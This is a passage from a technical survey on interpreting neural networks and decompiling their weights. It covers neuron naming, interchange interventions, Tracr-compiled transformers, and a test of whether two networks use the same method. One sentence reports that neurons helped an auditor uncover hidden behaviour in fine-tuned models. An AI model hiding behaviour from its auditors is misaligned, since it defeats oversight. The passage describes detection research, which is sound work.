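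The values that pass between neurons may be hard to interpret even if the individual neurons are clear. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that concepts overlap in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the MLP neurons. If so, a decompiler could treat neurons as separate steps in a program but would still have to untangle the variables those steps read and write.

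Neurons are already useful for narrower jobs that don't require explaining how all the neurons work together. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

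### Names as hypotheses

Unlike a variable in source code, a neuron has no original name to check against, so any name for it is a hypothesis about what it does. In an example from Shone and Dunlap, one neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion weights adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts look unrelated until one checks what the neuron adds, and an existing automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

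We can test such a name by checking what it predicts. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model their descriptions of neurons and asked whether each neuron would fire on a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because even a vague description like "American geography" would probably pick out most of the passages that activate a neuron for Colorado. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network undid 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron.

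*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for testing descriptions on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. One reason to interpret models is to predict their behaviour in situations nobody has tried, where a description that works only on ordinary text would be least reliable.

A language model's inputs and outputs have reliable labels because they are tokens from a known vocabulary. Only the names of the variables between them need testing. A stripped binary has fewer reliable labels, mainly the names of library functions and any strings it contains.

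### What a network makes easier

An analyst can pause a binary in a debugger, read its memory and change a value. Researchers can do the same with a network at any point, with far less preparation. Most networks run the same operations whatever the input, so Li and colleagues needed only one trivial input to exercise every operation in an executable. The tests for decompiled C, by contrast, often missed whole branches. Researchers still cannot learn a network's whole behaviour from one input, because different inputs activate different units.

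Researchers can also differentiate a network. In the absolute-value example at *x* = 3, the derivative of the output is 3 with respect to *a*₁ and 0 with respect to *a*₂. Increasing *a*₁ slightly would raise the output, while changing *a*₂ slightly would not affect it. One backward pass gives such a derivative for every weight, even if there are billions. Nothing similar exists for machine code, where changing one bit of an instruction may crash the program. D-RASP's pruning depends on derivatives because it adjusts thousands of gates together.

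Derivatives describe only small changes around one input. At *x* = 3, the second unit appears to have no effect, although the network's output depends on it for every negative number. When Gupta and colleagues tested methods for finding circuits, one that removed connections and measured the effect did better than two that relied on simple gradients.

A more direct test, called an *interchange intervention*, is to move a value from one run to another. Suppose a network is meant to compute (*a* + *b*) × *c* by storing the sum *a* + *b* in a particular place. For the inputs 1, 2, 3, the sum is 3 and the output is 9. For 4, 5, 1, the sum is 9. If researchers repeat the first run but insert the stored value from the second, the output should become 9 × 3, or 27. Any other result means the network does not use that place for the sum.

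A language model that receives only a printout of the weights cannot use any of these methods. As Ahmed points out, its task is closer to reading a program than to observing a computation.

### Making constructed weights resemble learned ones

Only constructed weights come with a known program, so several researchers have tried to make them look more like learned weights without losing the program. Lindner and colleagues introduced the compression that Baker later used. It reduced the residual stream of one Tracr network from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of accuracy. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 would be a match. The original network used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed one apparently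 stored the position as a single number. The RASP program therefore no longer described the compressed network exactly.

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to follow the Tracr program, using three penalties. The first penalizes wrong outputs. The second penalizes outputs that differ from the Tracr network's after the same interchange intervention on both networks. The third penalizes any change in output after an intervention on parts of the network that the program does not use. Without the third penalty, a network can satisfy the first two while those parts still help compute the output.

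They and their colleagues produced 86 such networks, 85 of them from Tracr programs. In the example they plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. But setting unused parts to zero affected the output, which may mean that the networks do not follow their programs perfectly. Each network is also tiny and performs a single task. Training one usually took between one and eight hours on one processor, so training networks for TraDe's 533,000 pairs at that speed would take at least 60 years.

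In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) put RASP algorithms into an existing language model, GPT-2-large. They trained it to do each task while keeping the compiled program's variables readable in its residual stream. The table compares accuracy on familiar inputs with accuracy on inputs unlike the training data.

| Task | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs, ordinary fine-tuning |
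|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for balanced brackets | 99.9% | 98.5% (three times as long) | 88.6% |
| Adding numbers | 95.0% | 0.9% (four digits) | 6.6% |
| Counting a letter | 99.2% | 2.8% (three times as long) | 3.5% |

The network still seems to implement the bracket algorithm. For the other two tasks, it matched the program's behavior only near its training data, though the compiled programs could not handle some of the unfamiliar inputs either. A decompiler trained on such pairs of networks and programs could learn to return a neat program that the network does not follow.

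OpenAI researchers took the opposite approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training language models in which almost all the weights are zero. These models have circuits that are easier to understand, but they are less capable than ordinary models with the same number of weights. The approach could help developers who are willing to train a model this way, but not people who want to decompile an existing one.

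### Testing whether two networks use the same method

Two programs can produce the same output for every input and still work differently. To check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, one program might sort the list and another might count duplicates. Comparing outputs cannot distinguish them, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a test that can, without requiring a description of either method.

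The test first makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its answers, so each variant still uses the same method. It then asks whether network A's internal activations are more like those of its own variant or those of network B, and does the same for B. If *s* is the number of times a network is closer to its own variant over *n* rounds, with two comparisons in each, the score is

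1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If A and B use the same method, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so *s* is close to *n* and the score is close to 1. If they use different methods, each network is always closer to its own variant, so *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

The researchers wrote six RASP programs for the ten-number task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 networks from each. Networks from the same program scored high when compared with each other. The average score was 0.43 between networks from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. In another experiment, language models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits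 earlier work in which researchers found different circuits in the two families.

The same test could check a weight decompiler. Researchers would compile the recovered program with Tracr, make realistic variants of the result and compare them with the original network. A low score would suggest that the program gets the right answers by a different method, and so might stop matching the network on unfamiliar inputs. But to make variants of the original network, researchers would first have to know which of its parts matter for the task, which is hard to work out in a large language model.
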